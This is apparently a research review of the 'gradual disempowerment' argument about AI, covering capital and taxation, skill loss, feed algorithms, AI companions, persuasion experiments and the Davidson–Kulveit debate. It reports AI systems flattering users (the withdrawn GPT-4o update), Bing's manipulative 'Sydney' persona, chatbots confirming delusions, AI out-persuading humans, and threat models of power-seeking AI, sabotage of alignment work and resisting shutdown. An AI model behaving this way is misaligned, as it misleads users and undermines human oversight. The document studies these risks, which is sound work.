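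But Norway is only a partial test of the argument, because oil gave its government another source of income without replacing Norwegian nurses, soldiers, programmers and civil servants. Most adults kept their jobs and could still strike, resign or refuse an order. No oil state has done without human labour altogether. The Gulf states come closest to doing without their own citizens' labour, because they rely heavily on foreign workers, who have very few political rights.

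### Living from capital

Davidson's main economic objection is that people can lose their wages without losing their income. The income from machines goes to their owners, who are people. AI advisers could invest for people, much as fund managers do now. If AI systems earned their own wages, owners could copy the systems so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the systems' running costs, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

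Replacing lost wages through taxation could be affordable. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60. If AI raises total income to 500 and wages fall to zero, a 12% tax on all income would pay everyone what they used to earn. This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity as a whole must become poor when its labour loses its value.

It is less reassuring for people who own little. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5% of household wealth. If AI made every investment grow tenfold and then pay 5% a year, someone who started with $1 million would receive $500,000 a year. Someone who started with $10,000 would receive only $5,000, and might have lost a $50,000 salary. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, but doubts that the owners of capital would also lose their power unless their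 AI systems worked against them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that the concern goes beyond inequality, because a society in which people can no longer rise through work may also stop changing.

Replies to Davidson's post argue that ownership is less secure than it looks, because shares and savings have value only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Davidson answers that this is already true. But a worker today who loses their savings can recover by continuing to earn, whereas a person without wages may go hungry, as a pensioner might after losing their pension.

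Owners also need access to good investments. One commenter points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even if such a company later sells shares to the public, private investors will already have taken the gains from its earlier growth. Another commenter objects that the same legal restrictions would keep out most AI systems. If so, the restrictions help explain why some people would gain at the expense of others, but not why people would lose out to machines.

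A further reply is that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for "His Majesty", although the king has long had no say in how the government spends it. This is an imperfect example of quiet disempowerment, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution. Owners who noticed they were losing control might also fight to keep it.

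Taxing AI may be harder than taxing wages. An employer can deduct tax from a salary before the worker receives it, but Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies can transfer software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries and record their profits there. An AI-run company might also disguise its systems' consumption as investment. Governments could reduce these practical problems by cooperating, as some already do on taxing multinationals.

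The larger difficulty is that both parts of Davidson's answer rely on the state, which would have to enforce the property rights of people who can no longer strike and keep collecting the tax and paying it out. Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the interest. People would then not depend on a new government decision every year, though they would still need the government's courts. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens, while workers still have labor to withhold.

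## Dependence, persuasion and cultural change

Voters will support a tax on AI only if they notice that they are losing influence and still want to keep it. Heavy reliance on AI could weaken both conditions. People who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill to check its work, products that learn to hold attention may change what people believe, and people attached to an AI companion may resist any limit on it. Each of these effects can reinforce itself, and they may spread through culture to people who hardly use AI.

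### Losing a skill and needing the tool

When people hand a task to a machine, they practise it less. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes alone and 40 minutes with AI, so the AI saves 20 minutes. After two years the analyst is out of practice and would need 90 minutes alone. The AI now saves 50 minutes, although it has not improved. The analyst therefore has more reason to use it and gets even less practice. The analyst also becomes worse at catching mistakes, because checking a report takes much the same skill as writing one.

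Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested part of this loop in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without chatbots. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot, so the harm depended on how the tool worked.

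The students were still learning, so the experiment is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill than that it can erode one they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

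Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, a lost skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. An employer can also break the loop of growing dependence by making staff work without the tool from time to time, as airlines do when they have pilots practise flying by hand. But practice takes time, so a company under competitive pressure may cut it.

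### Products that learn to hold attention

A video service funded by advertising has a reason to show whatever people watch longest. It offers a viewer several clips, records which one holds their attention, and offers more of that kind. Those clips influence what the viewer wants to watch next, and the service records the new choice as further evidence of their taste. If angry clips hold attention slightly longer than calm ones, the service will show more of them and creators will make more of them, even if nobody wants an angrier public.

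Chatbots can develop in a similar way, because developers train them partly on users' ratings and people often rate agreement and flattery highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the part of the signal that limited flattery. The company acted quickly because the flattery was obvious and many users mocked it, but subtler flattery might have lasted much longer.

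It is less clear whether algorithms that choose what people see also divide them politically. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had made emergency changes to its normal feed during the study, so the comparison may not reflect how the algorithm usually worked.

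Two later experiments on the platform X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days. Participants who saw fewer posts hostile to the opposing party or to democracy rated that party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it cooler by a similar amount. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, found that switching the algorithm on for seven weeks moved users' opinions on several issues to the right. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, and neither change significantly altered hostility between the parties. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see without it.

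These results show that the choice of posts in a feed can affect opinions within weeks, but they don't support the claim that algorithms are the main cause of political division. Gauthier and colleagues' result also suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. All three experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while politicians and publishers kept writing for the unchanged feeds. The experiments therefore can't measure how algorithms affect what people post.

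### Attachment to AI companions

Some people use a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. If they confide in it more, it can respond more personally, and they may make less effort with other people, which leaves them more dependent on it for company. A developer that then limits the conversations or makes the chatbot less affectionate will hurt its most devoted customers, some of whom may move to a less cautious rival. The longer the developer waits to make these changes, the more attached its users become and the more business it stands to lose.

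OpenAI encountered this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a new model and many users protested that they had lost a companion. Within days it restored the old model for paying customers. Users' attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT until February 2026, when, by OpenAI's account, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Sharma and colleagues looked at 4,150 conversations in which users of Anthropic's Claude models showed moderate or severe attachment. Most often, the user treated the AI as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some users kept "memory files" to preserve a companion's identity across conversations, and worried that message limits would cut them off. The paper also cites two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health.

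### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues mainly aimed to measure how often conversations with AI could undermine people's judgement. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system could wrongly convince them that the forest is only scrub, press them into ranking jobs above nature when they don't really believe that, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

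Because researchers can seldom tell from a single conversation what a user truly values, the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as whether a user had handed a moral judgement to the AI. It sampled 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

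Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe distortion of value judgements and severe distortion of actions each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

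The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of use, was below 1%. The AI agreed too readily with users' existing beliefs more often than it made things up, which it rarely did. Users then built on its agreement. In some conversations it agreed that strangers were following the user. In others it wrote complete romantic messages for the user and specified when to send them.

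The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI.

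Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the trend. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. As models made fewer plain errors, for example, fewer users may have left ratings to complain, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

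Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had apparently come to believe something false, but not when they had acted against their values, presumably because they noticed only the latter harm. A developer that trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour that misleads people.

Anthropic's standard training signal seems less harmful than the raw ratings, though it doesn't solve the problem. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and collected 32 answers to each. They then selected answers with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answer is better. The selection left the share of disempowering answers about the same, so the loop neither strengthened nor corrected the behaviour in this test.

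The study covers one company's chatbot, and two of its four authors work for that company. The other two co-wrote the argument about gradual disempowerment with Jan Kulveit, so the two works don't provide independent support for each other. The study also analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not show whether one user became more dependent over a year, which matters most for the feedback argument.

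The paper suggests how dependence could matter to society before AI replaces people entirely. Companies may come to rely on teams in which people approve decisions made mostly by AI. If those teams outcompete people who work alone, their output will spread even if it reflects the values of the people in them less and less.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI could speed up such changes if it is more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with 6,923 participants. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved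 opinion than that chat did, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the topics | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
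| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

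The AI's main advantage was apparently how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the average number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

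In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and neither AI nor canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations would accumulate in people who consult a chatbot every day.

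The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, typically for 14 minutes in the policy experiments. Campaigns may struggle to hold people's attention that long, and AI may have less of an advantage over a trusted friend or doctor. But the developer of a chatbot that people already consult does not have to seek their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer could influence public debate by deciding which positions the chatbot will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to it.

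### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and his co-authors are concerned with cultural change in general, not only deliberate persuasion. They treat culture as a process of selection in which ideas, customs and stories compete, and those that people copy most become common. Until now, every idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on, so a custom that killed or impoverished its followers tended to die out with them or lose ground to the customs of more successful groups. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

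A harmful custom can last only as long as enough of its followers live and raise children. This limit has never been a strong protection, and foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove even this limit. AI systems can write stories, decide who sees them and discuss them with readers, and they don't need healthy human communities to keep running.

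Suppose each believer in a harmful idea recruits 0.8 others on average before giving it up. This loop gain is below 1, so the idea dies out if only people spread it. If AI systems also recruit 1,000 people in each round, the number of new believers rises until it levels off at 1,000/(1 − 0.8) = 5,000 a round, and it stays there for as long as the AI systems keep recruiting.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a loop through training data. AI systems produce text, people and algorithms spread some of it, and developers train later systems on the result. The best-known example, which Kulveit and colleagues also use, is "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative, although nobody had programmed it to be. Users provoked it and published its replies, which journalists then wrote about. That text could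 then enter the training data of other models, and researchers found they could easily prompt models from other companies to behave like Sydney.

Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop, rather than people, spread Sydney. This is overstated, because people provoked Sydney, found it fascinating and wrote the articles about it. A model that imitates Sydney on request may also be playing a famous character, as it would play Hamlet. Microsoft soon restricted the length of conversations, which made the behaviour much rarer in Bing. The case is good evidence that a pattern from one AI system can reach others through published text, but not that such a pattern can spread without human interest or against developers' efforts.

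### Would people pay for a culture that serves them?

Tom Davidson accepts that this old limit on harmful ideas would disappear, but doubts that culture would turn against people. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI produces nearly all culture, people will still decide what to consume as long as they have most of the money. Some will choose things that harm them, as some already do on TikTok. But feedback will correct this, because they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who choose better and do well.

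Kulveit replied that Davidson treats people's tastes as fixed, whereas culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore influence what consumers want to buy. As an example, he claimed that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts about American politics influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are. He gave no evidence for this effect on Musk. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will control that influence too. But owners may care more about profit than about how their products affect the audience. Another participant pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money.

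Davidson's correcting feedback also depends on how visible the harm is and how soon it appears. Someone who can't put down their phone may lose a job within months, and friends will notice. If a belief takes thirty years to do damage, or harms everyone equally, people will have no one better off to copy.

A different objection is that content favouring human interests could attract readers without making up a large share of the total. One commenter recalls that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who mocked people like them, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make wit plentiful. If groups that favour human interests paid for only 1% of AI-written content, that content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people who found it more appealing would choose it. One per cent of a million articles is 10,000, far more than anyone could read.

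This argument is strong if people search for what they want, but weaker if an algorithm chooses for them or if repetition matters more than quality. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people see a message generally varies far more than how persuasive it is. The effects they measured also faded within months. If lasting influence requires repetition, a side with 99% of the content has an advantage even when its individual articles are no better.

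Sahoo considers cultural change the most dangerous kind because it can change what people want, so they may not feel that they have lost anything, as they would if they lost a job. This is plausible but hard to test, because people's contentment could be evidence of a good culture or of a successful takeover. Sahoo proposes an index that would track how much culture people still make, select and discuss with one another, and how diverse AI's output is. Such an index could show that people's role was shrinking, but not whether the culture still served them.

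Experiments can detect changes that the people affected don't notice. Gauthier and colleagues measured a shift in political opinions by comparing users with and without the algorithm. Researchers could run similar trials over several years, comparing people who use AI for advice or company with people who don't. These trials would have to start soon, because researchers will struggle to find a comparison group once nearly everyone talks to AI every day.

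## Whether obedient AI systems would prevent gradual disempowerment

A loyal AI adviser could warn people that they were losing skills, income or political influence, and help them respond. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument therefore ask how people could lose power to machines that follow their instructions. Christiano put a version of this question to Critch, and Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops it most fully.

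### The objection and its premises

Davidson's objection depends on four premises:

1. People will own or control the AI systems that matter.
2. If those systems are aligned with their owners, they will use any power they gain on the owners' behalf.
3. The people who run the leading states and AI companies want to keep their power, and truthful AI would tell them if they were about to lose it.
4. These people are few enough to agree on limits when competition threatens them all.

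If all four hold, somebody stays in power. Humanity as a whole could lose power only if AI systems stopped serving their owners, which is misalignment and may end in an ordinary AI takeover. Most people could still lose their power to other people.

Davidson therefore regards gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misalignment and the concentration of power, not as an important risk of its own. He can imagine everyone losing power even after researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Even if his guess is right, the risk could be worth attention, since someone who put the probability of those other disasters at 20% would put this one at 2%.

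### Aligned with whom

The two sides often mean different things by "aligned". In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit took it to mean that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could lose power to such AI without a small group of people taking charge. He would agree with Davidson if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

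Suppose an AI system is drafting a country's budget, and cutting pensions would free money for data centres. Whether it proposes the cut depends on whom it serves.

| The system serves | What it does | Who could lose power |
|---|---|---|
| The finance minister | Whatever the minister decides | Parliament and the public |
| The finance ministry | Whatever meets the ministry's targets, such as growth | The public, and eventually the minister |
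| Each citizen, through a personal adviser | Warns pensioners and helps them organise | People with poor advisers, or who ignore good ones |
| What all citizens would want on reflection | Weighs everyone's considered wishes | Perhaps nobody, but no one knows how to build it |

Kulveit sees a dilemma in the first two rows. If the American government's AI systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. If the systems serve the state, officials end up approving decisions that no person really makes. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

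The answer to Davidson's second question depends on how the state trains its AI. A ministry that promotes its staff for raising growth will probably judge its AI by growth too, even if the constitution promises to protect everyone. The AI would then be obedient by the ministry's standard, and pensioners could still lose. Davidson's first question is harder to answer, because a minister who noticed the problem would have a strong personal reason to act.

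### Owners who don't give the orders

Kulveit doubts that such a minister would be free to act. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than they control it. For example, a chief executive who refused to automate might lose the job to someone who would.

Mowshowitz makes a similar point about ownership in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He expects many people to let their AI systems act independently, because owners who insist on directing everything will lose to owners who don't. An instruction to make as much money as possible would be enough for people to lose control, even if the systems never disobeyed, misunderstood their instructions or conspired. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen missed this in his response to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, because Cowen assumed that people would own every AI system and therefore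 control it.

However, owning something without directing it is common and often works well. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do from day to day, yet they receive dividends and can vote to replace the board. An owner's power depends on how much it would cost them to take back control. An owner who could replace an independent AI system tomorrow and lose 2% of their income has only delegated the work, while one who would go bankrupt by replacing it has much less power in practice than in law.

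### Kings who kept the title

Kulveit's main historical example is the British king, since officials still collect taxes in his name. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. After French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793, other kings had good reason to give up power peacefully. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is the familiar takeover scenario.

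The history gives some support to both sides. War and revolution broke the power of the English crown, but much of what remained disappeared peacefully. No British monarch since 1708 has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament, although the legal power to do so still exists. By 1834 the king could use his formal powers only with political consequences he wasn't willing to accept. That year William IV dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons, but the prime minister he preferred failed to win a majority at the next election, and within months the king had to take the old one back.

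Kings lost power because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials who could refuse them. A ruler with obedient machines would need far fewer such people and might be harder to remove than any king. Because of this important difference, the British case supports Davidson's expectation that power will concentrate in a few hands at least as well as it supports Kulveit's view.

The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries are a closer parallel to delegation to AI. They let officials known as mayors of the palace run the court, and later the army. The kings kept their title for decades after losing most of their power. In 751 one of the mayors, Pepin, deposed the last king of the line and sent him to a monastery. But the mayors wanted power for their own families, so they resemble power-seeking AI more than obedient AI.

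### Bargains that give away the future

In a reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that powerful people might knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system act freely afterwards. If some rulers accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same, because they can't protect the distant future if they lose the competition now.

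Such a bargain can appeal to someone who discounts the future only moderately. Suppose a ruler expects a constant income forever but values it 3% less for each year of delay. Income after the first hundred years then makes up only about 5% of the total value (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The ruler would give it all up for a rise of slightly more than 5% in income during the first hundred years. Davidson thinks people who expect to live for centuries will be more careful.

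Davidson also replied that this story involves misalignment, since the ruler could have handed control to AI that represented their interests. His critic disagreed because the ruler had chosen the bargain. The critic's main worry, though, was that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI. People could then know how to build obedient systems and still not use them, for fear of falling behind. In that case Davidson would be right that the immediate cause was misalignment, but a technical solution to alignment would not have prevented the outcome.

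### Whether the powerful could agree on limits

Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies could all end up powerless. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could help them negotiate. As a last resort, he suggests, they could retreat to a bunker while their AI delegates competed, and control the delegates' resources later.

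Even a small group that wants an agreement may fail to reach one, because its members have to divide the gains. Suppose unrestrained competition would give a stronger state 50 and a weaker state 30, but they could share 100 if both held back. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off. If the stronger state demands 65 because it is ahead, and the weaker one demands 45 because it has more people, their demands exceed the 100 available and the competition continues. Kulveit's co-author raised this problem in general terms and pointed out that no way to split the gains is clearly correct.

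Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined hundreds of senior officials and company staff, many of whom held ideologies that denied there was a problem. Their motives for restraint might be weak, because they would face a wasted distant future rather than their own deaths. They might also be unable to check one another's promises. Before trusting a rival's AI system to keep an agreement, a country would want its own system to inspect the rival's code and training data. The rival would refuse, fearing that the inspecting system would pass on the rival's secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought an outcome as extreme as total disempowerment unlikely.

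The company heads who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 kept releasing products, which gives little support to his optimism. But they were not yet facing the loss of their own positions, and that threat would give them a much stronger reason to accept binding limits.

### Rule by a few people

Even if Davidson's objection is correct, most people have little reason to be reassured, because AI systems that always obeyed their owners could leave everyone else worse off.

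Davidson accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose work they don't need, and that power may pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. In this scenario, everyone else loses power gradually through market competition and cultural change. He worries more about a coup in which a few people use AI to seize power, because that would concentrate power further.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, another author of the original paper, told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours what politics might be like for people who live on a state income. They could get richer only by persuading the government to give their group more, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. They might also have to compete for the money with virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic or morally better than ordinary people. The same resources could perhaps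 run millions of these beings, and supporting people might begin to look irresponsible.

Davidson thinks that such a rich society could support everyone alive today very cheaply. This makes deliberate neglect less likely, since even a slightly generous ruler could afford to support them. But people would also depend on the generosity of every later ruler.

### Why the three systems might not hold one another up

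A numerical example helps to answer Davidson's question of why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another in their present good condition. Suppose each unit of economic influence that people lose costs them 0.5 units of political influence, and each unit of political influence they lose costs them 0.6 units of economic influence. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If automation takes away 10 units of economic influence, the total economic loss is

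10/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3.

The same loop also works in people's favour, so a tax that gave them back 10 units would eventually restore 14.3. Reinforcing feedback enlarges a change in either direction, but it doesn't explain why influence would start to fall or why it would stay the same. Only correcting feedback can keep influence steady, for example if voters respond to falling wages by demanding higher taxes on AI.

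Mass unemployment during the Great Depression helped to produce a public pension system in the United States in 1935, but in Germany it helped to bring Hitler to power in 1933. Both governments still needed workers and soldiers, so neither case shows what happens when that need disappears.

Duvenaud thinks this need is what has kept the systems in good condition. He attributes the spread of democracy to competition among states, because those that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. If he is right, AI would remove what supports all three systems, and none would be strong enough to repair the others. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the three influence one another but disputes the argument's starting conditions.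 Mowshowitz doubts the starting point for a different reason. He thinks today's institutions often serve people badly, and that people do well anyway because there is so much surplus to waste.

For the loop to turn downward, AI would have to reduce the need for people in several systems at about the same time, and the losses would have to spread faster than people could repair them. Those with the power to intervene would also have to fail to notice the process or benefit from letting it continue. This could happen even with a loop gain below 1. If automation took away another 10 units every year and the gain were 0.3, people would lose about 14.3 units a year for as long as the automation continued.

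In the discussion, Davidson conceded part of this argument, agreeing that ordinary economic competition could make people more willing to hand power to AI even if they had not yet become poorer. He still prefers to describe the result as competitive pressure to rely on misaligned AI.

### Leaving the problem to future AI

Another reply is that people don't need to solve this problem now. Davidson argues that a takeover or coup might become obvious only when it was too late, whereas gradual disempowerment would be visible as it developed. People would understand it better by then and could use powerful AI to respond. He also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. If millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, spent years on alignment research, fairly well-aligned systems would soon produce better-aligned ones. Badly misaligned systems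 might sabotage the work, but that danger is part of the risk of AI takeover.

Kulveit answered this kind of reasoning in "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2025). The "shell game", named after the street trick in which the pea is never under the cup the player picks, is answering a concern about one system by relying on another. He observes that people who hear about the economic danger say the state will redistribute income. When told that the state may stop responding to citizens, they rely on culture and democratic values, and when told that culture may drift too, they go back to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them rely on systems that the same change is weakening. The "flinch" is a tendency to change the subject to a more familiar risk.

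He argues that powerful companies and governments will build the most capable future AI systems and influence what they are aligned to, so these systems will not be faithful personal representatives that people run in their garages. By the time AI is clever enough to solve gradual disempowerment, those institutions may already need people less and have less reason to ask for a solution.

Kulveit's description of how people avoid the argument is not evidence that the argument is true, and a problem in one system may have a solution in another. His point about timing is stronger. Alignment research might produce AI that serves its makers perfectly, but it would not determine who those makers were. Good advice also helps only if someone takes it, and political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. Davidson, arguing against his own position, suggested that companies might even stop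 selling AI that told unwelcome truths. He expects limits to this, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and companies could keep truthful models for their own staff.

### Powerful AI without powerless people

Some of these arguments assume that if AI gains power, people must lose it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) shows that this doesn't follow. It distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. Someone who has illegitimate power over others disempowers them. But when a researcher cures cancer, she may become rich and able to do more, and her patients can do more too. AI systems would mainly seek power to do things, because it helps with almost any goal.

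Bales describes three ways in which people could become powerless: domination, in which others have illegitimate power over them; incapacitation, in which they can no longer build good lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity has lost its influence over the course of civilisation. If AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to people, humanity would be largely disenfranchised, though people might live well. A dictator with obedient AI would dominate nearly everyone, but humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

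Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment are plausible mainly if AI systems have goals without limit in time or scale. To gain from controlling people, an AI system would also have to be strong enough to control them, but not so strong that it had no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. Even then, it might do better by trading with people than by using force. Bales discusses AI systems that actively seize power and sets aside more gradual routes, though he mentions that many uncontrolled systems with modest goals might together take the resources people need. Obedient systems could have a similar effect on people who owned no AI systems, if each system secured land, water and electricity for a different owner.

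Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving big decisions to them with leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. One of Bales's examples suggests when handing over control might be acceptable. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power to help them. Players can also leave the team, so the comparison holds best if people can take back control from the AI.

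### Systems that people can switch off

A working off switch on every AI system would not guarantee that humans avoid gradual disempowerment. Suppose a thousand banks use AI to approve loans within seconds. Any bank could return to human staff, but it would lose customers to the others, so no bank can change how the industry lends on its own, even though each controls its own system.

A regulator could order all banks to switch off their AI systems at once, and obedient systems would comply. Off switches are therefore valuable, because a hostile AI would prevent a coordinated shutdown. But someone has to be willing to give the order and accept the consequences. If the banks no longer employ anyone who can assess a loan, lending may stop for months. If AI also distributes food and runs the power grid, switching it off could kill more people than leaving it on.

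Mowshowitz expects that agreeing to restrict the use of AI would be much harder than agreeing to pause its development, because every firm and person that benefits from a system has a reason to keep it. Winner suggests that people disconnect from a system for a while. Doing so would show how much they depend on it, but they would have to try it while they could still manage without the system.

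## How slow damage becomes a catastrophe

A process can be beyond anyone's control and still do little harm. Even if no bank could afford to stop using AI to approve loans, borrowers might be content. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. Anyone who predicts one therefore has to explain what damage the process would do and why people couldn't repair it.

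### Three endings

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endings, which can overlap:

- **Extinction:** no living humans remain.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people survive but can never regain the institutions, knowledge and industry that a viable civilisation needs.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people survive and may even prosper, but they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future for good.

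Extinction is the hardest outcome to argue for. People live in very different places and some depend little on electricity or trade, so even if a disaster brought down every government, something else would have to kill the survivors. Arguing for permanent collapse requires a reason why the survivors could never rebuild, even with different institutions.

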